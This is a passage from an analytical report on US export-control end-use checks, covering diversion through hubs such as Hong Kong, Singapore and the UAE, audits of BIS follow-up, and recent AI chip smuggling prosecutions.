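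Posing as a trader is also easy. In one of the Russia-related checks that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed, BIS tried to visit a buyer supposedly based in Hong Kong. The company did not answer BIS's request and had no premises there.

Finally, exports to a hub may face looser license rules than exports to the goods' final destination. Commerce Department officials told GAO that smugglers had sent integrated circuits through Hong Kong to mainland China. The circuits needed a license for export to mainland China but not, at the time, to Hong Kong, so the exporter could ship them to Hong Kong legally, and the violation began only when someone sent them on.

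### GAO's study of 13 hubs

In April 2012, GAO published a study of end-use checks in 13 places: Canada, China, Cyprus, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia, Malta, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. GAO drew up this list itself because none of the agencies it contacted kept one. It considered the busiest ports, earlier diversion cases, the addresses of companies on BIS's lists, and where BIS had stationed export control officers. Because of that last factor, the list was likely to include places that already received many checks.

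| Fiscal year | Rated Commerce Department checks worldwide | In the 13 hubs | Share in the hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 376 | 197 | 52% |
| 2009 | 547 | 317 | 58% |
| 2010 | 489 | 290 | 59% |
| Total | 1,412 | 804 | 57% |

The hubs accounted for only 31 percent of the department's license applications in those years, so the department was concentrating its checks there. It rated about 265 of the 804 checks (33 percent) unfavorable.

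Most of the problems were in three places. Hong Kong, Singapore and the Emirates had about 36 percent of all rated checks but nearly 62 percent of the unfavorable results worldwide. A check in one of these three places was thus about three times as likely to end badly as a check anywhere else:

(62 ÷ 36) ÷ (38 ÷ 64) ≈ 2.9

The department could expect many more unfavorable results from an extra visit to one of these hubs than from one elsewhere, at least if it chose the buyer in the same way. But the ratio does not measure how much more diversion there was in the hubs, since specialists may have had better tips about traders in Dubai than about factories in Germany.

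The 33 percent figure also excludes every check without a clear result. The department made 1,619 post-shipment verifications in the three years, but there were only 1,412 rated checks of both kinds combined, so at least 207 visits or attempted visits must have ended as "limited" or inconclusive. A front company that had vanished before the officer arrived might well have been among them.

### Goods that needed no license

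The department rated 238 post-shipment verifications in the hubs unfavorable, and 223 of them (94 percent) concerned goods shipped without a license. The share rose from 88 percent in fiscal 2008 to 97 percent in 2010. These figures alone don't show that unlicensed exports are far more likely to be diverted, because the share also depends on how many unlicensed exports officers checked.

According to GAO, the department made 913 post-shipment verifications of unlicensed exports worldwide, 636 of them (70 percent) in the 13 hubs. With so many checks there, the hubs would have produced many unfavorable results even if unlicensed goods were no riskier there than elsewhere. GAO did not publish the number of unfavorable results for unlicensed goods outside the hubs, so readers cannot compare the rate of unfavorable results for these goods in the hubs with the rate elsewhere.

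GAO also did not publish the number of checks on licensed goods in the hubs, but its other figures limit how high the unfavorable rate for those checks could be. At most 636 of the 804 rated checks there concerned unlicensed exports, so at least 168 concerned licensed exports or license applications. About 42 of the checks in this second group were unfavorable (265 minus 223), a rate of at most 25 percent. The rate for unlicensed exports was at least 35 percent (223 of 636). If GAO's two sets of figures cover the same checks, unlicensed exports did have the higher unfavorable rate, but the gap could be much smaller than "94 percent" suggests.

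Part of the gap probably comes from how specialists choose their targets. BIS may check some licensed sales simply because the product or region is sensitive. An unlicensed sale has no application, so BIS may be more likely to notice it through a tip or an open investigation. Licensing also screens out some bad buyers before anything ships.

A program limited to licensed exports would have missed 223 of the 238 problems. Such a program would also not cover the license-free sales of AI chips to the Emirates. GAO warned of the same trade-off between licensing and post-shipment checks in 2012, when the Obama administration planned to loosen controls on less sensitive military goods. A State Department official told GAO that fewer license requirements would mean more checking after shipment.

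### The State Department's results

The State Department made 492 of its 1,915 Blue Lantern checks on weapons sales (26 percent) in the same 13 places. It rated 22 percent of those 492 checks unfavorable, compared with the Commerce Department's 33 percent. If the State Department already counted refusals and failed confirmations as unfavorable, as it does now, the real gap was probably wider. The gap fits officials' statement to GAO that civilian goods with military uses were at greater risk of illegal transshipment than weapons. But weapons almost always need a license, so the gap may again partly reflect licensing.

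Southeast Asia was already a transit route in the early 2000s. The Export Law Blog's *Beware My Power, Blue Lantern's Light!* (2007) reproduced a list of unfavorable Blue Lantern results for fiscal years 2002 to 2004. Malaysia had the most, with 15, mostly for aircraft parts, and Hong Kong and Singapore had eight each. The list does not include the number of checks in each country, so a high count could just mean many checks.

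### From Minnesota to roadside bombs in Iraq

In 2008 and 2009, American and allied forces in Iraq found radio modules in the remote detonators of roadside bombs. A company in Minnesota had made the modules for uses such as connecting office computers to printers. With a powerful antenna, the modules could transmit data up to 40 miles.

The modules had reached Iran through Singapore. The most detailed account is the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2010), which contains only accusations. But one defendant, Lim Yong Nam, pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted that he and others had sent 6,000 modules to Iran, according to the department's *Singapore Man Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison for Plot Involving Exports*.

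In June 2007, an employee of Opto Electronics, a Singapore company with an Iranian owner, asked the manufacturer for 6,000 modules. When the manufacturer asked who would use them, she said they were for "a local customer in Singapore", and it told her that $93.50 each was its best price unless she gave more details. A week later, she asked Lim's company, NEL Electronics, to take over the order. NEL passed it on to a third Singapore company, Corezing International, which had five addresses in Singapore (one of them a post office box), three in Hong Kong and two in mainland China.

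Corezing bought the modules for $69.30 each and sold them to NEL for $77. NEL charged the Iranian buyer $85. Using two middlemen to hide the buyer therefore added 23 percent to the manufacturer's price, but the buyer still paid less than the $93.50 that the manufacturer had quoted his employee.

Within a month, two apparently unrelated companies in Singapore asked the manufacturer for exactly 6,000 modules each. The first had been vague about the customer. An exporter that compared new orders with recent failed ones might have noticed the match without an inspection, and a company that sells AI servers could make the same comparison with little effort.

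The modules left the US in five shipments:

| Shipped from the US | Modules | Left Singapore | Days between | Modules later identified in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 24, 2007 | 700 | September 2 | 9 | 0 |
| September 12, 2007 | 1,300 | September 19 | 7 | 0 |
| October 26, 2007 (released November 28) | 2,000 | December 5 | 7 after release | 15 |
| January 14, 2008 | 500 | January 21 | 7 | 1 |
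| February 5, 2008 | 1,500 | February 12 | 7 | 0 |

The modules flew from Singapore to Tehran through Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok. An officer who wanted to see them in Singapore would have had about a week to get there, including their transit time from the US. They sat at a freight forwarder rather than at NEL's office, and the Justice Department found no sign that Lim or his partners ever handled them.

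A later visit could still have been useful. NEL had claimed to be a manufacturer that needed the modules for a telecommunications project in Singapore, but it could not have shown an officer the modules or the project.

### The shipment that the Commerce Department held

The best opportunity came on October 29, 2007, when the Commerce Department detained the shipment of 2,000 modules. It held the goods for 30 days. Corezing at first refused to name its customer, citing a nondisclosure agreement, but then sent the manufacturer a form with the false story about NEL's project. The department released the modules on the basis of that form. A week later they were on their way to Iran, and 15 of the 16 modules that investigators later traced to the network came from this shipment. (The plea documents mention 14 recovered modules in total.)

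The story had also changed. In September, a Corezing representative had told the manufacturer that the modules were for a wireless modem maker in the Philippines. The manufacturer had heard both versions, but it is unclear from the indictment whether the department had. Someone who compared them would have had good reason to ask for a visit.

The indictment does not mention an end-use check. One may have taken place anyway, but if the department relied on the form alone, it missed an unusually easy check, because it had the goods and NEL could neither ship them on nor claim to have sold them already. When a shipment of AI chips is detained, BIS should make what amounts to a late pre-license check, keeping the chips until an officer has seen the place where the buyer says it will install them.

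Holding shipments for checks would delay honest buyers. A month's delay can be expensive for a data center, so BIS would need officers who could visit within days, or clear criteria for which shipments to hold.

### How investigators found the network

The public records do not show what first led investigators to the network. The department detained the shipment about six months before soldiers recovered the first of the traced modules in May 2008, so it already had some reason to be suspicious. The detention may have been part of a wider effort. Four days earlier, Lim had sent the Iranian buyer a news article about an American crackdown on companies that smuggled bomb parts to Iran. In September 2008, the US also unsealed charges against a separate network of 16 people and companies in Iran and the Emirates whose electronics had turned up in bombs in Iraq, according to JURIST's *US indicts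 16 over dual-use electronics exports to Iran* (2008).

Investigators could match the serial numbers of modules recovered from the bombs to particular shipments, which proved that goods declared for Singapore had ended up in Iraq. But this method was slow. All five shipments had left Singapore before anyone found the first module, and the Commerce Department did not put Opto on the Entity List until January 2010, nearly two years after the last shipment.

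It added 15 people and companies linked to the network in October 2011, when prosecutors unsealed the indictment, according to the Justice Department's *Five Individuals Indicted in a Fraud Conspiracy Involving Exports to Iran*. Singapore arrested four suspects at US request. Indonesia detained Lim in 2014 and extradited him in 2016, and a US judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison in 2017.

GAO wrote that bomb parts had reached Iran through Hong Kong, but the Commerce Department's listing notice in the Federal Register (2011) names Singapore as the route for the modules. GAO may have meant other components, since it also describes a member of the network that sent American goods from Hong Kong to Iran.

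The indictment also describes a second scheme, which an end-use check would have been even less likely to catch. Prosecutors alleged that Corezing bought 55 military antennas through a one-person company in Massachusetts for a listed price of $81,950 and had them sent to Singapore and Hong Kong. On the shipping papers, the seller put their total value at $705. Because the declared values were so low, nobody had to file an export declaration, so a specialist searching the export database would have found no record of the shipments to select for a check.

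An AI server declared as a $40 package would attract attention, but a smuggler could describe it as a cheaper model. Exporters' sales records would therefore be a useful check on the official shipping data.

### Russia after February 2022

In February 2022, the US imposed strict controls on exports to Russia and Belarus, covering many goods that had not needed a license before. Russian buyers turned to companies in other countries. BIS responded by doing many more checks where it suspected transshipment.

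| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total | Unfavorable or unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 | 17.8% |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 | 20.1% |
| Total | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 | 19.5% |

The finding rate among completed checks rose sharply, but the last column rose only slightly, and that increase could easily be due to chance. Officers may have become better at turning a vague suspicion into evidence of a violation.

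Even the number of checks is uncertain. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says BIS told the subcommittee it had made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in the same two years. The inspector general counted 676, but included only checks that BIS's case system listed as mainly about Russia or Belarus, so BIS may have given the subcommittee a broader count. If so, the table omits the ratings of about half the checks.

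### Where the chips went and where the officers went

American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. The subcommittee drew on work by three groups that had examined weapons from the battlefield or traced the chip trade: Conflict Armament Research, the Royal United Services Institute (a British defense think tank) and the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics. The subcommittee focused on Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments because their products appeared most often among the foreign components.

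The researchers found that Russia got these goods mainly through third countries. The places they identified include Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Armenia and Georgia. Exports by the four chip companies to countries on the list rose substantially after the invasion.

The best-documented mismatch between trade and checks is in the Caucasus. The four companies' combined exports to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022. Their exports to Armenia alone were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021. Yet BIS conducted only five Russia-related checks in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in Georgia.

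Some of the growth may have been legitimate, particularly in Armenia, where trade was so small that a few large orders could multiply it. But a twelvefold increase in a country next to a major smuggling route warranted more than five checks. BIS sends traveling sentinel teams of two agents to countries that no export control officer covers. A team can make 25 to 30 checks in a week, so Armenia's five checks amounted to about a day's work.

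One obstacle was money, because the teams had no budget line of their own. BIS officials told the subcommittee that BIS could send a team to such a country only every two or three years. A smuggler can set up a company, use it and close it between visits. BIS used the teams for about a fifth of its Russia-related checks, and extra money from a Ukraine aid law allowed it to send them more often.

For AI chips, BIS could use trade data to decide when to make a visit. If a country's imports of AI servers suddenly exceeded what its known data centers could hold, BIS should send a team within weeks, regardless of where its permanent officers were stationed. This would not catch smugglers who kept their orders small or split them among several countries, but it would make smuggling more difficult for them.

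### Why favorable checks and a growing trade can coexist

Russia's imports of battlefield goods fell at first but had largely returned to their prewar level by the end of 2023, according to KSE Institute figures that the subcommittee cites. Over much of the same period, BIS rated 80 percent of the 676 checks favorable, which does not contradict the import figures.

BIS may have visited the wrong buyers. Many American-brand chips are made in Asia and can reach a distributor in Hong Kong without passing through the US. American export records would not include such a shipment, although American rules may still cover the chips. A reseller could also have shown an officer genuine sales to local customers and not disclosed its other sales.

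The trade figures are therefore better evidence about the outcome than the ratings, but customs records in hubs depend on what traders declare. Components recovered from weapons provide an independent check on both the figures and the ratings. However, unless investigators can date the manufacture or sale of a chip found in a missile, they can't rule out that it reached Russia before the controls began.

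### What may have slowed the flow

Governments tried several measures besides visits. In July 2023, the US, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed on a list of 38 types of goods that Russia wanted most for its weapons, including some electronics. By February 2024 the list had grown to 50. The list gives exporters and customs officers a manageable number of products to watch. Sharing it also makes it harder for smugglers to replace an American part with a European or Japanese one, because the other governments are looking for the same goods.

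BIS and the Treasury Department's financial crimes office issued joint alerts in 2022 and 2023 about signs of export control evasion. Banks were an important audience because a smuggler can hide goods at a freight forwarder but still has to pay for them. In the module case, Corezing paid the manufacturer by bank transfer from Singapore for every shipment, while the money from Iran entered farther down the chain. The manufacturer's bank would have seen an ordinary payment from a Singapore trading company, but a bank in Singapore that handled the middlemen's accounts would have had a better chance of noticing the Iranian connection.

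BIS also told the inspector general it had added more than 815 companies and people in Russia, Belarus and other countries to the Entity List for supporting Russia's war. A listing cuts off a known supplier, but probably not for long if the people behind it can use another company. The buyers of the modules moved their order from Opto to NEL to Corezing in less than four weeks, more than two years before BIS listed any of the three companies. Listing is likely to work better against a large distributor with a reputation to lose than against a firm with a post office box.

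Exporters could also have done more. As of September 2024, none of the four chip companies had a compliance program that fully met BIS's recommendations, according to the subcommittee. The recommendations were voluntary, and BIS reviewed the programs of only four semiconductor-related companies between fiscal 2022 and May 2024. BIS argued that voluntary cooperation worked better than a rule that had to fit both manufacturers and distributors. That concern about detailed rules is reasonable, but it is a weak reason not to review the companies whose chips investigators kept finding in missiles.

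It is hard to tell how much any of these measures achieved. The inspector general did not verify BIS's account of them, and the subcommittee based its conclusion that the controls had been ineffective largely on the recovery in imports. But the import figures end in 2023, about five months after the first shared list and before the longer one. They are good evidence that the early controls and checks were not enough, but they provide little evidence about whether the later measures worked.

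Import totals can also hide an effect on prices. If Russia spends as much on chips as it did before the war but pays 50 percent more for each one, it gets a third fewer chips. The smuggling premium is a useful measure of how well controls work because it reflects everything that makes smuggling harder, including the risk of a visit. In the module case, the middlemen's 23 percent suggests that the controls in place in 2007 were only a minor obstacle.

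AI chips have moved through some of the same hubs, and BIS could track the same premium for them by comparing the price of a smuggled server in China with its normal price elsewhere. The comparison would have to allow for shortages and for the warranties that smuggled servers lack. A rising premium could also mean that Chinese demand had grown, so BIS would need an estimate of how many chips were arriving.

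## Acting on a failed check

When a buyer fails a check, the officer can't stop the next shipment, so stopping it depends on what BIS does with the officer's report. A failed check should put the buyer on the Watch List. Depending on the rating, it can also lead to a preliminary inquiry (an investigative lead) or a public listing.

BIS screens license applications against the Watch List. Goods that need no license involve no application, and the exporter can't see the list, so an entry alone would not stop the sale. Only a public listing would warn the exporter. The Watch List's gap is serious in the hubs, where nearly all the unfavorable verifications in GAO's 2012 study concerned unlicensed goods.

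Penalties take much longer. BIS can fine a company or take away its export privileges, but it has to persuade the Justice Department to bring criminal charges. A case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close, according to the May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. Of the 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus that BIS opened during the audit period, only seven had closed. The auditors had planned to examine how BIS prosecutes violations, but dropped that plan because too few cases had closed.

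### What happened after failed checks

GAO reported in 2004 that the Commerce Department had rated 81 post-shipment verifications unfavorable worldwide in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and put 53 companies on the Watch List. The gap between the two numbers may be harmless, since one company can fail several checks. But companies on the list could still get licenses. A senior official told GAO that an unfavorable check was the opinion of two individuals, whereas a licensing decision had the backing of several departments. That is a good reason not to treat a rating as conclusive, but a weak reason to give it only a minor role. The department could not tell GAO how many of the companies had received licenses after failing a check. It gave one example of a denial, after a verification found that a buyer was diverting crime control equipment to China.

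Officials also told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment verification. This is weak evidence that checks rarely lead to cases. The department's database did not record how a case had started, so the claim was hard to confirm. The department also closed only nine cases with criminal convictions in fiscal 2001 and 2002. If one conviction in ten typically began with a check, there would still be a 39 percent chance that none of the nine did.

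In 2006, GAO compared the Watch List, which then had about 50,000 names, with other government records. It found 147 parties missing, including known violators and buyers that BIS itself had judged suspicious. BIS had no specific criteria for who belonged on the list and did not regularly review it. Even with a complete list, screening would have missed some buyers because the computer system did not automatically check every party to an application, a failure GAO found in at least 1,187 applications over eight years.

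For its 2012 study, GAO gave the Commerce Department a list of 26 unfavorable checks from Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but could not confirm that the companies were on the Watch List. The companies may have been listed, but the department should have been able to show that they were. In a similar test, the State Department had listed the parties in 9 of 11 unfavorable checks and referred 6 for possible investigation. The samples were too small for a firm comparison between the departments.

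The Commerce Department stopped updating its public Unverified List after August 2008, when it broadened the grounds for adding buyers to the Entity List, and by 2012 it was considering abolishing the Unverified List. A buyer that officers could not verify therefore faced no public listing unless the evidence justified adding it to the Entity List, a much more severe measure. BIS later revived the Unverified List.

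Some results never led to a listing. A 2020 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 27 checks that officials had carried out but BIS had not closed by April 2018. Two concerned exports from 2010 and 2011, so the general five-year limit for bringing a case had passed. For 7 of 39 trips by traveling teams, specialists entered the results in the case system more than a year after the team returned.

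### The delays in the 2026 audits

The May 2026 audit has the best data on delay because the auditors reviewed all 94 unverified checks related to Russia or Belarus from fiscal 2022 and 2023.

| When BIS put the buyer on the Watch List | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 4 | 22 |
| 60 to 180 days after closing the check | 0 | 20 |
| 180 to 365 days after | 0 | 10 |
| More than 365 days after | 18 | 5 |
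| Never | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 65 |

BIS told the auditors that adding a buyer to the list should take days, but the slowest entry took 706 days. BIS made 19 of the entries only after the auditors asked about them, which probably explains many of the delays of more than a year. It never listed another 15 buyers, so 34 of the 94 (36 percent) were missing from the list when the auditors asked.

Even fewer checks, 8 of the 94, led to a public entry on the Unverified List. BIS does not require a listing in every case, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated the parties in another 19. One of these cases involved the Hong Kong buyer with no premises there. The officer had recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

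BIS did better with investigative leads, but 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks (18 percent) had none. BIS officials said specialists had taken other action or that oversight had been poor. They blamed the late Watch List entries on the heavy workload after the new Russia sanctions. The specialists were surely busy, but 94 unverified results in two years is less than one a week, so it is more likely that nobody was making sure the entries were made.

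The June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong supports this explanation. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of 642 post-shipment verifications were still open, including the 23 that officers never carried out. Specialists had not submitted the other 76 for closure by the deadline, which is 5 days after an unsatisfactory result and 10 days after a favorable one. As a result, BIS had not opened investigative leads for 5 checks or added the buyers from 13 checks to the Watch List. The auditors do not say how many of the 76 were unsatisfactory, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these numbers.

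BIS managers learned about the overdue checks from the auditors. The case system cannot send alerts, so supervisors have to open the files one by one to find late checks. BIS does not plan to add alerts because it intends to replace the system. Until then, even a weekly list of open checks, with the date of each visit, would be a large improvement.

BIS accepted both audits' recommendations on follow-up. It agreed to revise its guidance and training, set up controls that track each verification until it is closed, and report the outcomes regularly to its head of enforcement. It also agreed to have supervisors confirm the follow-up before closing a check. After the June audit, BIS added the missing Watch List entries or opened leads, and marked the buyers in the 23 missed checks for extra scrutiny.

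BIS objected to the finding that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce controls on China and Hong Kong, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. This is a fair objection to the wording. BIS also blamed the previous administration, which is less convincing because the problem is much older. In January 1999, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1999) looked at 192 licenses that required the exporter to send in shipping papers so that the department could arrange a verification. Sixty-six had expired without the department closing them out. When staff contacted the exporters, 23 said they had never shipped anything, and staff could not reach 10 others. At least three of the exporters with expired licenses were still receiving new ones.

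### Whether checks deter diversion anyway

Defenders of checks that lead to no case usually argue that the checks deter diversion. A buyer who expects a visit may decide not to divert the goods, and a program that deterred everyone would produce no cases. GAO acknowledged in 2004 that the checks "may have some deterrent value".

Deterrence depends on what the buyer has to lose. Let *c* be the chance of a visit, *s* the chance that the visit exposes the diversion, *f* the chance that BIS then acts, and *L* the buyer's loss if it does. A buyer who cares only about money will be deterred if

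profit from diversion < *c* × *s* × *f* × *L*

Suppose a buyer can make $3 million by diverting 100 AI servers. If BIS has an 8 percent chance of visiting the buyer, an 80 percent chance of catching the diversion when it visits, and an 80 percent chance of acting on what it finds, the buyer has about a 5 percent chance of being punished. The punishment would have to cost the buyer more than about $59 million to deter the diversion. A large data center company that depends on American chips could easily lose that much. A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, might cost $10,000 to replace, so its expected loss is about $500. Even if BIS visited every buyer, caught every diversion and always acted, the expected loss would rise only to $10,000.

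These numbers are invented, but they show that better follow-up mainly deters established companies. The people behind a shell company may fear prison, but only if the US can reach them. The calculation also depends on what buyers believe about the risk. Most have probably never read an audit of BIS, so they may fear BIS more than its record justifies.

The closest thing to a test came after October 2022, when BIS began threatening to list buyers whose governments blocked checks. Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, said in written testimony that China had not allowed a check for over two years before the change. BIS completed over 130 checks in the year after it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Even if the threat, rather than the end of China's lockdowns, caused most of the increase, it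 only changed cooperation with visits. A company can admit an officer at one site and still resell servers from another.

None of the audits measured whether checks reduce diversion. GAO reported in 2006 that BIS had no performance measures for how well its controls protected American interests. Twenty years later, the inspector general wrote that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much checks improve compliance. Checks could plausibly deter large buyers from diversion, but BIS has never collected the evidence to show that they do.

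BIS could test whether expecting a visit deters buyers from diverting AI servers. It could choose half of the new buyers at random, tell them when they order that an officer will visit within six months, and then have officers visit both groups and check serial numbers. If servers were missing less often in the warned group, the warning would be deterring diversion. If 10 percent of unwarned buyers and 5 percent of warned ones diverted servers, BIS would need over 400 buyers in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

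BIS could also use the planned increase in officers to test whether officers reduce diversion. If it opened the new posts in random order, it could compare places that already had an officer with places that did not yet have one. It would have to measure diversion with something other than the checks, such as the price of smuggled servers or unexplained jumps in re-exports. It would also have to watch neighboring countries, because smugglers might move there.

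### Why a slow listing hardly hurts a shell company

Suppose a shell company receives 100 servers on the first day, another 100 on day 30 and another 100 on day 60, and then closes. An officer visits on day 20 and finds no data center. If BIS blocks further sales by listing the company within 5 days of the visit, it stops 200 servers. If it takes 30 days, it stops 100. If it takes 60 days, it stops none, and the company has already closed.

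The May 2026 audit found that after 68 of the 94 unverified checks, BIS either took at least 60 days to put the buyer on the Watch List or never did. The auditors counted from the day BIS closed the check, so the time since the visit was longer. Assuming a visit on day 20 is also optimistic, because some specialists search for shipments a year or more old. The network that sent radio modules to Iran moved its order through three companies in less than four weeks.

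Listing a shell company late is still worthwhile, because the people behind it may reuse an address or bank account that BIS has on file. But a program that relies on lists of company names will usually lag behind them, because they can switch to a new company that isn't listed yet.

### Faster action for AI chips

BIS could act faster if it imposed a temporary hold while deciding whether to list a buyer. When an officer cannot find the servers, BIS could stop further AI chip sales to that buyer for 30 days, starting the same day. The hold would end early if the buyer showed the officer the servers, and BIS would have to justify any extension. An honest firm that had only moved offices would face a delay of a few weeks but avoid the reputational damage of a listing.

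Such a hold is practical because there are few manufacturers. BIS could notify the main chip and server makers within hours, and they could tell their distributors. This would not work for an ordinary electronic part, which has far too many sellers. BIS would need staff to issue and review holds every day, and its recent record suggests it does not have them. The hold would also have to cover sales that need no license.

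A hold on one company does little if the smuggler can order through another. BIS and the manufacturers would therefore have to compare buyers' owners, directors, addresses, bank accounts and order details. Much of this information comes from the buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* warns that checks based on buyers' forms are only as reliable as the answers, and won't stop people with a strong financial reason to lie.

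BIS could approve large sales for a particular data center and apply any hold to the site as well as the buyer. To start again, a smuggler would then need access to another site with enough power and cooling for AI servers, which would cost far more than registering a new company. Someone could still move the servers after a visit, so officers would have to return.

Holds would also make it easier to punish careless sellers, who are often within reach of American courts when the buyer is not. In December 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized BIS for not imposing large fines despite publicly acknowledging that they were needed. The staff also wanted BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate clear warning signs and a violation follows. A seller can dispute whether a warning sign was clear, but it would have difficulty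 claiming it didn't know if it shipped after receiving a hold notice.

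## How AI chips have been diverted and how it was found out

A Chinese company that wants to use restricted AI chips can buy smuggled ones, buy through a foreign subsidiary, or rent from a data center in another country. Only smuggling is diversion of goods in the strict sense, but politicians often treat all three as one problem. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, the chairman complained of "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

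Moving restricted chips to China without a license is smuggling, but Chinese-owned companies abroad could generally buy them without a license before November 2023, and renting them was generally legal until November 2026.

A Chinese AI model trained on Nvidia chips is weak evidence of smuggling, since the developer may have rented them. Criminal cases provide better evidence because investigators have traced particular chips or servers.

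### Three American cases

The best-documented case is Operation Gatekeeper, announced in December 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to mainland China, Hong Kong and other places. The total includes failed attempts, so less than that may have arrived. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

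Prosecutors also charged two men, one who owned a technology company in New York and one who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing company. Both were in custody when the department announced the case, and the charges against them were still allegations. The inspectors mentioned in the complaint worked for a Hong Kong logistics company, not for a government.

End-use checks could have done little against this network. Its members allegedly told sellers that the chips were for customers in the US or in countries where no license was needed, collected the chips in American warehouses, and exported them under false descriptions. A BIS officer abroad visits the foreign buyer named in an export record, but a sale to an American customer has no foreign buyer. A specialist searching shipping data for AI chips would also have missed boxes declared as ordinary computer parts. To catch such a scheme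 early, someone would have to ask whether new American customers really have a data center.

The department did not disclose how the investigation began. Officials evidently detained some of the equipment, since one defendant allegedly discussed what story might get it released. The Houston company and its owner had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Either a detained shipment or a suspicious payment could have been the first lead.

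*AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a review of recent cases by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, describes a much larger case. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people. They accused a cofounder of the American server maker Super Micro, who was then a senior vice president, of directing the diversion of $2.5 billion in Nvidia-powered servers to China through an intermediary in Southeast Asia.

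If the accusation is true, the seller's screening offered little protection, because someone near the top of the company wanted the sales to go through. The size of the trade would also have made it easier for outsiders to question. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, assumed a price of $40,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips, or about 7,800 servers with eight chips each. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, so all of them together would draw nearly 80 megawatts before cooling. An intermediary that claimed to use the servers itself should have been able to name the data centers and show their electricity bills.

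Shareholders sued Super Micro about a week after the indictment, alleging that it had concealed weaknesses in its export compliance. Such lawsuits make getting caught more expensive for a listed company, but not for a shell company, which has no public shareholders to sue it.

A separate indictment that month accused two US citizens and a Chinese national of using a front company in Thailand to acquire controlled chips for China. Alvarez & Marsal give no value for these chips. Pre-license checks are well suited to exposing front companies, but most Thai buyers didn't need a license until November 2026, so there would often have been no application to check.

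### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as its Ministry of Home Affairs explained in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its prosecutors have therefore charged suspected chip smugglers with deceiving the companies that sold them servers.

The main defendants are three executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), prosecutors say the executives conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by claiming that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The servers then went to Malaysia, and the authorities said they most likely contained items under American export controls.

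Officials cannot rely on a buyer's written promise, but in this case the promise gave prosecutors a basis for charges. American exporters should therefore get an end-user statement even from buyers in countries that will not enforce American rules. The statement should name the site and the final user so that a court can tell whether it was false.

Singapore charged three people in February 2025, a fourth in April 2026, and four companies in July 2026. In November it charged a fifth person and two more companies. Those two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The servers would have held about 7,300 chips if each had eight, but the reports do not give the models or the final destination.

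Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the investigation began with an anonymous tip, which had not come from any country. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) instead reports that the case came to light after an American investigation into DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose low-cost model had caused a stir in January 2025. The minister was in a better position to know what prompted the police. The DeepSeek affair probably explains why the case got so much attention.

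The affair also showed that sales data can mislead. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, but a Singapore minister said that products physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Companies often pay for goods in one country and have them shipped to another, so investigators need delivery records to know where to look.

### Megaspeed

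The most prominent case in the last weeks of 2026 was that of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. It denies wrongdoing, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) took the unusual step of issuing a joint statement about an open investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had begun examining the company after the department's own monitoring raised concerns.

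The dates below also draw on *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which describes a Bloomberg investigation, and *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (AsiaOne, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department begins to examine Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own investigation |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list |
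| After Nvidia's cutoff | Megaspeed imports $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, by Bloomberg's count |
| November 17, 2026 | The US confirms a criminal investigation |
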